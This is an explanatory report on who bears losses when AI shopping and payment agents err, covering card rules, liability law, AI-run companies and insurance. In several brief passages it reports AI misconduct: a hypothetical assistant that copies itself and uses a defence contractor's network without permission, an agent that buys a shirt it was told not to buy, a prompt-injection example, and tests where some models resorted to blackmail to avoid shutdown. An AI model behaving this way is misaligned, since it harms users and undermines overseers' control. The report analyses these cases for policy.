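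Visa addressed such purchases in a framework dated 18 April, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The law firm FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's rulebook now requires identity checks that follow the Intelligent Commerce specifications and use of the token Visa supplies. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing from another law firm, Goodwin, adds that companies offering agent payments must register with Visa, authenticate each user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep detailed records. Companies must keep order confirmations for 120 days, according to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish.

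These duties fall on the operator, which risks fines from the network if it breaks them. An operator can follow them all and still deploy an agent that picks bad flights. In April, Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents, and the company relied on separate products such as Agent Pay. EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the chip-card standards, published a draft framework for agent payments only in September.

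### Payments that nobody can reverse

An agent can also pay without a card, using Coinbase's x402 protocol. A website requests payment, and the agent responds with a signed transfer of stablecoins, digital currency designed to hold a steady value. The payment settles at once. FBT Gibbons explains that the protocol gives neither buyer nor seller a right to reverse it, and that US rules on unauthorised bank transfers do not protect the buyer.

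Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind a transfer, but they usually act only on a request from a court or the police, so a traveller with a ticket for the wrong day would have to ask the airline for a refund. This finality removes the risk of false complaints for sellers, but also a penalty for sending bad goods, unless the parties add escrow.

AP2 started with credit and debit cards, and its designers plan to add bank transfers and digital currencies. A buyer who pays by one of the new methods could have a signed mandate that proves the agent's error and still have nobody obliged to return the money.

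### Three failures the law treats differently

A payment can go wrong because a thief used the agent, the agent exceeded its instructions, or the agent followed them but chose badly. The table summarises who is likely to bear the loss in each case.

| Failure | US debit card or consumer bank transfer | US credit card | US wire or business transfer | UK payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the agent | Usually the bank | Card issuer or merchant | Usually the customer, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | Payment provider, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
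| The agent exceeded its instructions | Probably the customer | Merchant if the customer's dispute succeeds, otherwise the customer | Customer | Usually the customer, if they authenticated the payment |
| The agent obeyed and chose badly | Customer | Customer, though some disputes may succeed | Customer | Customer, perhaps with a claim against the agent's provider |

Under US law, liability for a transfer from a consumer bank account depends on whether the customer authorised someone to make it. A criminal who steals a password and sends an agent to spend the money has no such authority. But Goodwin explains that if customers give an agent their credentials, the law presumes that they authorised its payments, even those outside the scope they intended. They generally remain responsible until they tell the bank they have withdrawn the agent's access. FBT Gibbons reaches a similar conclusion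 but considers the question less settled, because the rules predate standing permissions of this kind and the regulator has not addressed the gap.

Credit cards protect customers more than wires and business transfers do. A cardholder can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant normally bears the loss. With wires and business transfers, the customer is generally responsible for a payment that passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure, even if nobody authorised it.

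The first two failures are hard to tell apart when a thief works through the customer's own agent. For example, hidden text on a web page might cause the agent to pay a fraudster. Because the customer gave the agent access, a US bank could argue that the payment was authorised. *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) describes a similar problem in the UK, where rules reimburse people tricked into sending money to a fraudster. It is unclear how those rules apply if the fraudster tricked only the software.

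Under UK law, liability otherwise depends on whether the customer consented in the agreed form, usually with a PIN or a fingerprint, even if an AI system filled the basket. A provider that skipped a required authentication step generally has to refund the payment. The authentication requirement makes overnight purchases difficult because the customer is asleep. Visa offers passkeys, a form of device-based login, which tie each agent purchase to a verified user's instruction. They are meant to support compliance with the European version of the requirement.

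Customers may also have a claim against whoever supplied the agent. Coyle expects UK consumer law to treat many mistakes as poor performance of a service, for which the remedy may be a repeat performance or a lower price. Neither remedy helps much if the agent bought a non-refundable ticket by mistake. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, cover AI software but not purely financial losses such as money lost in a mistaken payment.

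### A flight on the wrong day

Suppose the Denver agent books a non-refundable $480 ticket for Saturday. The card is valid, the price is under the limit, and the airline sells the ticket the agent ordered. The usual chargeback question is whether the cardholder authorised the transaction, and TinyFish uses a similar example to show why that question is too simple.

If the mandate included Friday as a limit, the airline's software should have refused the order. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, but the airline has to be able to check them. An airline that skipped the check would have a weak defence, because the signed record would show that it accepted an order outside the mandate.

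The mandate might more often include only the price and type of merchant. "Friday" then appears only in the traveller's conversation with the agent, which the airline never sees. The agent has exceeded its instructions, but its payment passes every check. With a debit card, the traveller probably loses $480. With a credit card, the traveller can argue that the ticket was not as agreed, and the airline can answer that it delivered what the agent ordered.

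If the traveller never mentioned a day, the agent followed its instructions but chose badly. The traveller might still claim that some conditions were obvious. Goodwin gives the example of a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. This is a problem of incomplete contracts, and banks' complaint departments will have to handle it.

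The same Saturday ticket can therefore count as a blocked order, a purchase beyond the agent's authority or a bad choice, depending on how much of the traveller's instruction was included in the mandate. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a starker case, in which an agent told to find a shirt but not buy it orders it anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service can each hold accurate records, none of which connects the charge to the instruction. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act under a user's authority to keep real-time records, but it would not expressly require records that link all the companies involved.

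### Where companies have put the loss

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect customers from mistakes by AI agents. The company's *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to cases where the agent is registered, the customer has authorised it to buy, and it has sent American Express the customer's authenticated intent. The company described the protection as a future offering and had not yet finished its specification for registering agents.

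Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one beside a busy street. The agent kept to the spending limit but chose badly, and ordinary payment law leaves the loss from that kind of error mostly with the customer. If the customer disputes the charge, someone will have to decide whether the room was quiet enough. Merchants can send details of the basket to help settle disputes, though an American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that this is optional.

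PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported in November that the bank was telling customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. That responsibility gives customers a reason to choose agents carefully and set tight limits. It gives an agent's provider a reason to improve only if customers can tell which agents make fewer mistakes.

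OpenAI has reduced the problem by requiring users of its ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, reports that the wallet's terms leave merchants responsible for delivery and returns and preserve the usual card protections. Approval would catch the Saturday ticket if the traveller read the date. Wagman, who founded an AI company, expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase does little more than speed up checkout.

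### Exclusion as a penalty

Banks and shops can also refuse to deal with an agent. In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* that other large US banks also restricted access. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have exceeded customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*).

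The restrictions then extended to cards. On 13 November, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported that JPMorgan was blocking purchases by agents that had been given card numbers by customers. Agents were already shopping with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

Exclusion can be a much heavier penalty than a refund. A provider that earns $2 per booking may barely notice one disputed ticket, but losing every customer of a large bank could ruin it. Exclusion also requires no lawsuit and no proof that a particular purchase was wrong.

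A ban on all outside agents, however, does little to reward good conduct. A provider that halves its error rate stays blocked with its careless competitors, so the ban gives providers a reason to improve only if the bank says what would get them readmitted. Selective exclusion, like ratings, needs reliable identities. Visa (2026) has announced an agent registry and a scoring service, which could support more selective decisions. Its Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check whether an agent has the network's approval.

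Blocked agents may also find another way to pay. According to PYMNTS, the payment company Stripe gives agents one-time virtual cards so that their purchases go through, although merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. If blocked agents used x402 instead, their users would lose chargeback protection, so a ban meant to protect customers could leave some of them worse off.

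A shop may exclude AI agents because they make mistakes, but it may also do so because they ignore its advertisements or compare its prices with a rival's. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop on a user's behalf. In *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, Goryachev (2026) described the purchases as unauthorised and the legal question as still open in August. The dispute is over Amazon's permission, which is separate from the shopper's. FBT Gibbons expects that such control over access will eventually raise questions of competition law.

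### Who could have prevented the mistake

Wagman suggests assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. When card networks introduced chip cards, they similarly assigned certain losses from counterfeit-card fraud to whichever party had not adopted the chip, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade.

Suppose an agent books 1,000 flights at $480 each and gets the day wrong on ten of them. Checking each date against the user's original request would cost the agent's provider 50 cents per booking and catch eight of the ten errors. The checks would cost $500 in total and prevent $3,840 in losses, so they would be worthwhile.

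A provider that bears none of the loss saves $500 by leaving out the check, unless enough customers notice and leave. The check pays for itself once the provider bears more than about 13% of the loss. The traveller could catch the same errors by reading every itinerary, but if each reading takes a dollar's worth of attention, that costs twice as much as the provider's check. The airline can catch the error only if the mandate includes the date, and then its software can do so almost for free.

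Under present rules, someone other than the agent's provider often pays for a wrong purchase. If a traveller successfully disputes a credit card charge, the airline pays for an error it could not see, and Goodwin warns that merchants with too many chargebacks risk losing their payment processor. Large merchants can make the agent's provider reimburse them by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. With a debit card, the traveller usually pays. American Express would pay under its promise. It cannot correct the agent itself, but it can refuse to register agents that prove expensive.

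Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment standards will solve this on their own, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute rules for agents, partly because banks expect calls from customers who say an agent misunderstood them.

Better records would make it easier to assign the loss, but they do not prevent every error. The agent drafts the mandate, so if it writes "Saturday" by mistake, the traveller has to notice before signing. A signature also cannot prove that the agent acted in the traveller's interest. An agent might choose a $480 ticket over an equally good one at $390 because the airline pays the agent's provider a commission, and the purchase would still be within the $500 limit and correctly recorded.

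A spending limit works regardless of how well the model was trained, because fixed code enforces it. It caps the loss on a single purchase, but an agent that could reuse the same permission might spend up to the limit several times. AP2 therefore forbids an agent to present another open mandate until a merchant or payment company has rejected the previous one. Within the limit, how well the agent chooses still depends on its training and on whether its provider has a reason to care.

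### Would refunds make users careless?

A user who can always get a refund has less reason to give clear instructions or read what they sign. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Goodwin expects some customers to claim that goods were not as agreed only because they dislike the agent's choice, with merchants bearing the cost.

The opposite rule, under which users bear every loss, has the same weakness because it gives the provider less reason to test its agent. Users and providers can each prevent some errors, so the rule has to give both a reason to take care. Users still have some reason to be careful with a full refund, because the traveller who gets $480 back may miss the Friday meeting.

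One solution is to refund only purchases that contradict a recorded instruction. A traveller who had specified Friday would get a refund for a booking on another day, but one who gave no day would not. American Express makes this comparison possible by requiring the agent to send the customer's authenticated intent. A small deductible, like the first 100 yuan that Eachnet eventually made its buyers bear, would discourage trivial claims. It would work less well for agents that make many tiny purchases, because a deductible larger than the typical payment would leave users with no protection.

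## Legal liability for what an agent does

Refund rules cover only the price of a purchase. They do not help a bystander whom an agent harms, or a customer whose loss is far larger than the payment. These people have to rely on liability, and a court has to decide who owes them money. Under present law, the agent itself cannot owe it, because software is not a legal person and so cannot own assets, make a contract in its own right or be sued.

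### Why an agent's contracts bind its user

Lawmakers dealt with contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. According to the official commentary, the intention behind the contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. If a firm's software agent orders toner, the firm therefore owes the price even if no employee saw the order.

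The act gives some relief to people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. For example, a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel the order if the program offered no chance to correct the error. The act gives no such relief to a firm whose own program makes an error, so the firm has to rely on the general law of mistake.

Existing law on contracts made by software may not help much with AI agents. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a program that had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. The platform reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made an obvious mistake. The court considered what the programmer knew, found no knowledge of the mistake, and held the platform in breach of contract. This approach fits AI agents less well because nobody writes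 down the prices that a language model will offer, whereas the programmer in *Quoine* had written the price into the code.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and was still arguing with the airline in February 2023.

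Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which included C$650.88 for the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fare would have cost, plus interest and fees.

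Moffatt won by showing negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so an operator that can show careful testing might do better. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

The award is a weak deterrent. Suppose an airline wrongly keeps C$650 from each of 100 passengers and only one of them sues. It pays back C$650, plus some interest and fees, and keeps more than C$64,000. Damages that only cover the victim's loss remove the airline's gain only if nearly every victim claims, and few people will spend 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars, as Moffatt did. The complaint may have had more effect than the ruling. In February 2023, a year before the decision, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that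 the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Some operators accept responsibility without a court order. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions an entrepreneur whose AI tools handled customer service for an online business. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing it to prevent further errors. An operator that has to pay for each mistake has a reason to do such testing.

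### Negligence and strict liability

The strength of that reason depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, an injurer pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that both rules can lead injurers to take proper care, but only strict liability makes them count the remaining harm when they decide how much of a risky activity to do.

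Suppose an operator's agent controls the heating in empty flats to save energy, and the operator makes more profit on large flats than on small ones. If the agent turns the heating too low during a frost, a pipe may burst and cause $10,000 of damage to the flat below. The chance of such damage is 3% per flat each winter, or 1% if the operator spends $50 on checks. The checks are worthwhile because they reduce the expected damage from $300 to $100.

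| Per flat, per winter | Large flat | Small flat |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before checks and claims | $200 | $120 |
| Cost of checks | $50 | $50 |
| Expected damage despite the checks | $100 | $100 |
| Operator's profit under negligence | $150 | $70 |
| Operator's profit under strict liability | $50 | −$30 |

The operator pays for the checks under either rule, since skipping them would expose it to $300 in expected claims. Under negligence, it then owes nothing for the floods that still happen, so it serves both kinds of flat. Under strict liability, it stops serving small flats. If its profit equals the whole value of the service, stopping is the better outcome, because serving each small flat creates $70 of value after the cost of checks but causes $100 of expected damage to neighbours.

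This difference matters for AI agents because operators can deploy them in large numbers. A company that has met the standard of care for one agent can run a million copies, and under a negligence rule it does not pay for the harm they cause despite that care.

Negligence also works only as well as a court can judge what care requires. A judge can see whether the operator installed a temperature alarm, but may never learn how thoroughly the operator tested the latest version of the model. Under strict liability, the operator gains from that testing even if a court would not have noticed its absence.

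Strict liability has drawbacks too. A neighbour who expects full compensation has less reason to report a drip early. If the service has large benefits that the operator can't charge for, such as lower emissions, strict liability may lead the operator to withdraw it from flats that should have it. Courts generally apply negligence to services and reserve strict liability for particular cases, such as defective products and unusually dangerous activities.

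### When the injurer cannot pay

Both rules assume that the injurer can pay. In a 1986 article, Shavell analysed what happens when it can't, which he called the judgment-proof problem.

An operator with $1 million in assets might run an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm, perhaps by shutting down the cooling in a large cold store of medicines. A safeguard costing $100,000 a year would reduce that chance to 0.2%. Expected annual harm would fall from $500,000 to $100,000, so the safeguard would save four times what it costs.

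The operator can lose no more than the $1 million it owns. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces its own expected loss from $10,000 to $2,000, so it will spend up to $8,000 on the safeguard, which is too little to cover the $100,000 price. The operator would need about $12.5 million in assets before the safeguard paid for itself.

A negligence rule works slightly better here. An operator that installs the safeguard has met the standard of care and owes nothing after an accident, so the safeguard saves it the full $10,000, which is still only a tenth of what is needed. Larger awards make no difference under either rule, because a court that orders $100 million instead of $50 million still collects $1 million.

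The operator will also run too many such agents, since it bears only 2% of the harm in an accident. A richer company can put itself in the same position by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Governments can require operators to hold minimum capital or insurance, or let victims claim from a wealthier party such as the developer. Where they do none of these, potential victims depend heavily on the agent's trained-in alignment, which does not weaken when its operator runs short of money.

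### Dividing blame between developer, operator and user

The cold-store accident might have several causes. The developer may have trained a model that misreads temperatures, the operator may have given it control of the cooling without an alarm, and the user may have told it to cut the electricity bill regardless of the consequences. Each has a reason to blame the others or the machine.

A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a defense close to the one Air Canada tried. The victim still has to prove negligence or some other ground for the claim. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was at fault, such as the system's developer or an operator who gave it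 bad instructions.

A US lawsuit against the software company Workday shows how liability can reach a supplier as well as its customer. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, claimed that the Workday screening tools employers used had discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age-discrimination claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the tools had discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a supplier whose software makes decisions for thousands of customers could face claims arising from all of them. That would give the supplier a much stronger reason to test its software than a complaint from one customer would.

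The European Union's revised product liability directive treats AI software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

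The neighbour could claim for the burst pipe against the company that sold the heating agent. If a defect in the underlying model made the agent defective, the neighbour could also claim against the model's developer as the maker of a component. Each would be liable for the whole loss and could seek a contribution from the other. A company becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by their own later updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

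The directive leaves large gaps for agents that trade. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but excludes purely financial loss and damage to property or data used only for professional purposes. It would therefore cover the neighbour's living room but not the medicines in the cold store. The directive is also less strict than the rule in the heating example, because an agent that is as safe as people are entitled to expect is not defective even if it sometimes causes a flood. A business that merely uses an agent is not its manufacturer, so claims against it depend mostly on national law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to help victims prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

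### Companies run by AI

All these rules apply to people and companies. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will also have to apply to AI agents directly.

In a hypothetical scenario set in 2030, a user accepts an assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, federal law enforcement agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the software involved no longer exists, and nobody accepts responsibility for the copy that approved the connection.

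The first difficulty in assigning liability is finding a human to hold responsible, which Arbel and colleagues call the problem of "thin" identity. "Know Your Agent" schemes try to solve it, but the responsible human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even one who is present and solvent may have been unable to predict or prevent what the agent did. Arbel and colleagues compare this with the case of a shop worker who commits a murder. The law may hold the employer liable for poor supervision, but it also punishes the worker, who knew of the plan and could easily have stopped. They expect that people will often be as poorly placed as the employer to prevent an agent's misconduct, because watching every decision would cost more than the agent saves.

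Their case for penalising agents is that agents already adapt to obstacles and setbacks as they pursue a goal, so an agent that learns that an illegal shortcut will hinder its goal should avoid the shortcut. This argument applies even if agents are not conscious and cannot suffer.

The penalty also has to fall on the right entity, which is the problem of "thick" identity. Arbel and colleagues illustrate it with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, one can accept every punishment while the other keeps the money. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair, and the law would have to treat the first pair as two agents and the second as one.

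Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts would need a secure digital certificate, which the owners would give to an AI manager. The manager could then grant narrower permissions to other agents, for instance to spend up to $500 on supplies. Any act carrying the certificate would be traceable to the owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

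Arbel and colleagues rely on the certificate for thin identity and on the A-corp's property for thick identity. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different aims could lose those resources to theft or a damages award, so it would have a reason to test and audit its subordinates. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive in the long run to behave as coherent agents that obey the law because breaking it is expensive, even if none of the AI systems inside them cares about the law.

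### Can an agent with nothing at stake be deterred?

An A-corp is meant to substitute for respect for the law where training has not instilled it. Like any such substitute, it would give its managers a reason to comply only where the penalty meets Becker's condition. And closing careless companies helps only future victims.

Critics doubt that penalties can influence AI agents. Kolt argues that software lacks the self-interest that fines rely on, and Hu and colleagues argue that punishment has no lasting effect on a model. Arbel and colleagues counter that an agent can treat a loss as an obstacle without fearing it. The toner experiment partly supports them, because the models did respond to fines that only their firm would pay. But a small fine made many of the models less compliant than no fine, which is not how a rational company run by AI is supposed to react.

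Damages can also come too late to influence an agent. Moffatt's award came 15 months after the chatbot's answer. An agent whose goal is to finish today's orders loses nothing if a court takes the company's money next year. The proposal therefore needs managers that care about the company's distant future, and a developer or owner would have to make them care. But many safety researchers hope to avoid models that have lasting aims of their own and a reason to accumulate resources for them.

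An A-corp also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem by itself. One with $1 million in assets would reject the cold-store safeguard for the same reason as any other company of that size. If an operator worth $20 million moved its agent into such a company, victims could have less money to claim than before, unless they could show that the owner was also at fault. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum for an A-corp's assets and stop its owners from withdrawing the profits before claims arrive.

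Desai and Riedl reject managing agents through incentives and penalties made for people. They argue that agents are software, which engineers can control more directly. Much online business passes through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels by which one program requests something from another. An agent using an API can do only what the API allows. For example, a restaurant could prevent an agent from ordering a thousand pizzas by setting its API to refuse orders for more than twenty. The limit works whether or not the agent understands the law or has anything to lose.

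Desai and Riedl still use the law of agency, the body of rules about people who act for others, as a specification of harms that designers should prevent. The law requires a human agent to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. They find these duties missing from current computer science and want developers to include them in alignment training. A shopping agent trained this way would not favour a seller that pays its operator a commission. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain their actions in ways that let users prevent or reverse mistakes.

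These measures affect a running agent more reliably than a lawsuit does, but somebody has to pay for them. The cold-store operator could install its safeguard but chooses not to, because it would bear only a fiftieth of the harm. Liability gives operators and developers a reason to do the engineering that Desai and Riedl recommend. An interface limit also catches only the errors its designer expected, so an order for nineteen unwanted pizzas would still go through.

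### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would allow companies to operate through AI agents without employees, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. These companies would have to include the word "Automated" in their names, which would at least warn the people who deal with them. The bill would also create a form of company that records its ownership and decisions on a blockchain.

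The bill would keep more humans involved than its publicity suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the blockchain form would need a human legal representative, and a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for obligations incurred in setting up the company, but only until the company was properly registered. Directors who configure or supervise an AI system would remain answerable for what it does.

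The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei replied in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, victims have a greater need for an identifiable pool of assets to claim against. He said he would rather have such a pool than "no protection at all" if an AI cheated him.

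That is the right comparison for an agent with no traceable operator. But victims of most commercial agents already have somebody to sue, as in the Air Canada case. A separate company with limited liability could leave them with a claim against fewer assets, and Milei does not explain in his reply how much money the company would have to hold.

Milei also used Harari's own argument against him. Harari had written that an AI cannot go to prison but would do everything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei concluded that an AI would have more at stake than a human executive and would probably stay strictly within the law. But a manager desperate to avoid bankruptcy may hide the harm or gamble on a risky recovery. Some Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests when they faced being shut down, so a wish to survive does not guarantee lawful conduct. Bankruptcy is also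 the same penalty for every harm larger than the company's assets. An AI-run company with $1 million would lose that $1 million whether it caused $2 million or $50 million in damage.

Other critics object to the legal status itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. París (2026) argues in *Milei's proposal for companies without human staff* that giving full legal personality to entities without consciousness, morality or the capacity to suffer would surrender the law to technology. Ordinary companies also lack those qualities, but the people who run them have them and can go to prison.

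Evidence is a more practical difficulty. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the most delicate legal question is how to attribute intention and liability, and how to prove a case, when a business has no human operators. A victim who sues for negligence normally asks what somebody knew and failed to do. In an automated company, the answer may be only in an agent's logs, and a court would need rules on who must keep them.

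*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the bill raised concerns about state oversight, money laundering and jobs when the minister responsible defended it in the Senate in June. *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that the bill then stalled until senators revived it in committee in August, where experts disagreed about it. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also provide for automated companies, but it includes rules on identifying their real owners, human responsibility and safeguards for third parties.

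## Insurance for AI agents

An operator can buy insurance against damages that a court might order it to pay. This helps victims, because an insurer can usually pay claims that would bankrupt a small operator. It might also improve agents' conduct. An insurer loses money when the agents it covers cause harm, so it has a reason to check them before anything goes wrong. But this depends on the law making somebody pay for the harm. Commenters in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

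### How an insurer could make an agent safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers' tools. Insurers can inspect a customer's safeguards, require new ones, charge safer customers less and refuse the riskiest. They can also make the customer pay the first part of each loss, called a deductible, and reject claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. Insurers see claims from many customers, so they can learn which safeguards work. US car insurers developed crash tests long before the government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

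The premium is the expected loss plus a margin for the insurer's costs and profit. Write *p* for the yearly chance of a claim, *L* for its size and *m* for the margin:

premium = *p* × *L* + *m*.

Suppose an operator's agents pay invoices for client firms. Each year there is a 2% chance that an agent pays a forged invoice and sends a thief $1 million of a client's money, which the operator would have to repay. For $8,000 a year, the operator could add software that checks bank details against a verified record, cutting the chance to 0.5%. The table assumes a margin of 25% of the expected loss.

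| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Premium based on risk | $25,000 | $6,250 |
| Cost of the check | $0 | $8,000 |
| Operator's total cost if the premium follows risk | $25,000 | $14,250 |
| Operator's total cost if the premium stays at $25,000 | $25,000 | $33,000 |

If the insurer prices by risk, the check saves the operator $10,750 a year. A developer whose model was better at spotting forged invoices could also benefit, because operators would pay less to insure agents that used it. The premiums are realistic for technology companies, which typically pay 0.3% to 3% of the maximum payout for professional liability cover, according to Trout.

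The last row shows how insurance can create moral hazard. An uninsured operator that could afford to repay the client would install the check, because it costs $8,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected losses, but an insured operator whose premium never changes would leave it out.

A deductible would have to be about $533,000 per claim to solve this problem. The check lowers the chance of a claim by 1.5 percentage points, so with a smaller deductible it would cost the operator more than it saved. The insurer could more easily make the check a condition of cover, provided it verified that the operator kept the check switched on.

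### Few claims, shared models and policy limits

Insurers normally estimate *p* and *L* from past claims, but AI agents have produced few claims, and each new model makes earlier claims less informative. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, adds that agents can behave unpredictably and often leave sparse records of what they did. Losses also vary widely. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS, lists AI-related losses from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic.

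An insurer could know its average loss and still go bankrupt if many of its customers used the same model. Suppose it covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If their agents fail independently, the insurer expects ten claims a year, with a less than 1 in 500 chance of more than 20. If a defect in a shared model means the agents can only fail together, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

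Insurers have survived some failures that affected many customers at once. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by widely used security software, cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to an estimate that Trout cites. Early reports showed no substantial rise in premiums. A failure in a leading AI model could cause much larger losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, includes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses.

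Insurance also has little effect on harm above the policy's limit. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once the harm exceeds a company's assets and any plausible policy, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse it gets. The same is true of the insurer, which pays the limit either way. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks.

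### What cyber insurance did for security

The closest precedent is cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand the market, in the hope that insurers would learn which protections worked and reward customers for adopting them.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this mostly did not happen. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but not that it had forgotten to enable it on old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so better security saved customers little. Interviews reported in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) suggest that insurers gathered little or no information about customers between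 signing a policy and renewing it, typically a year later.

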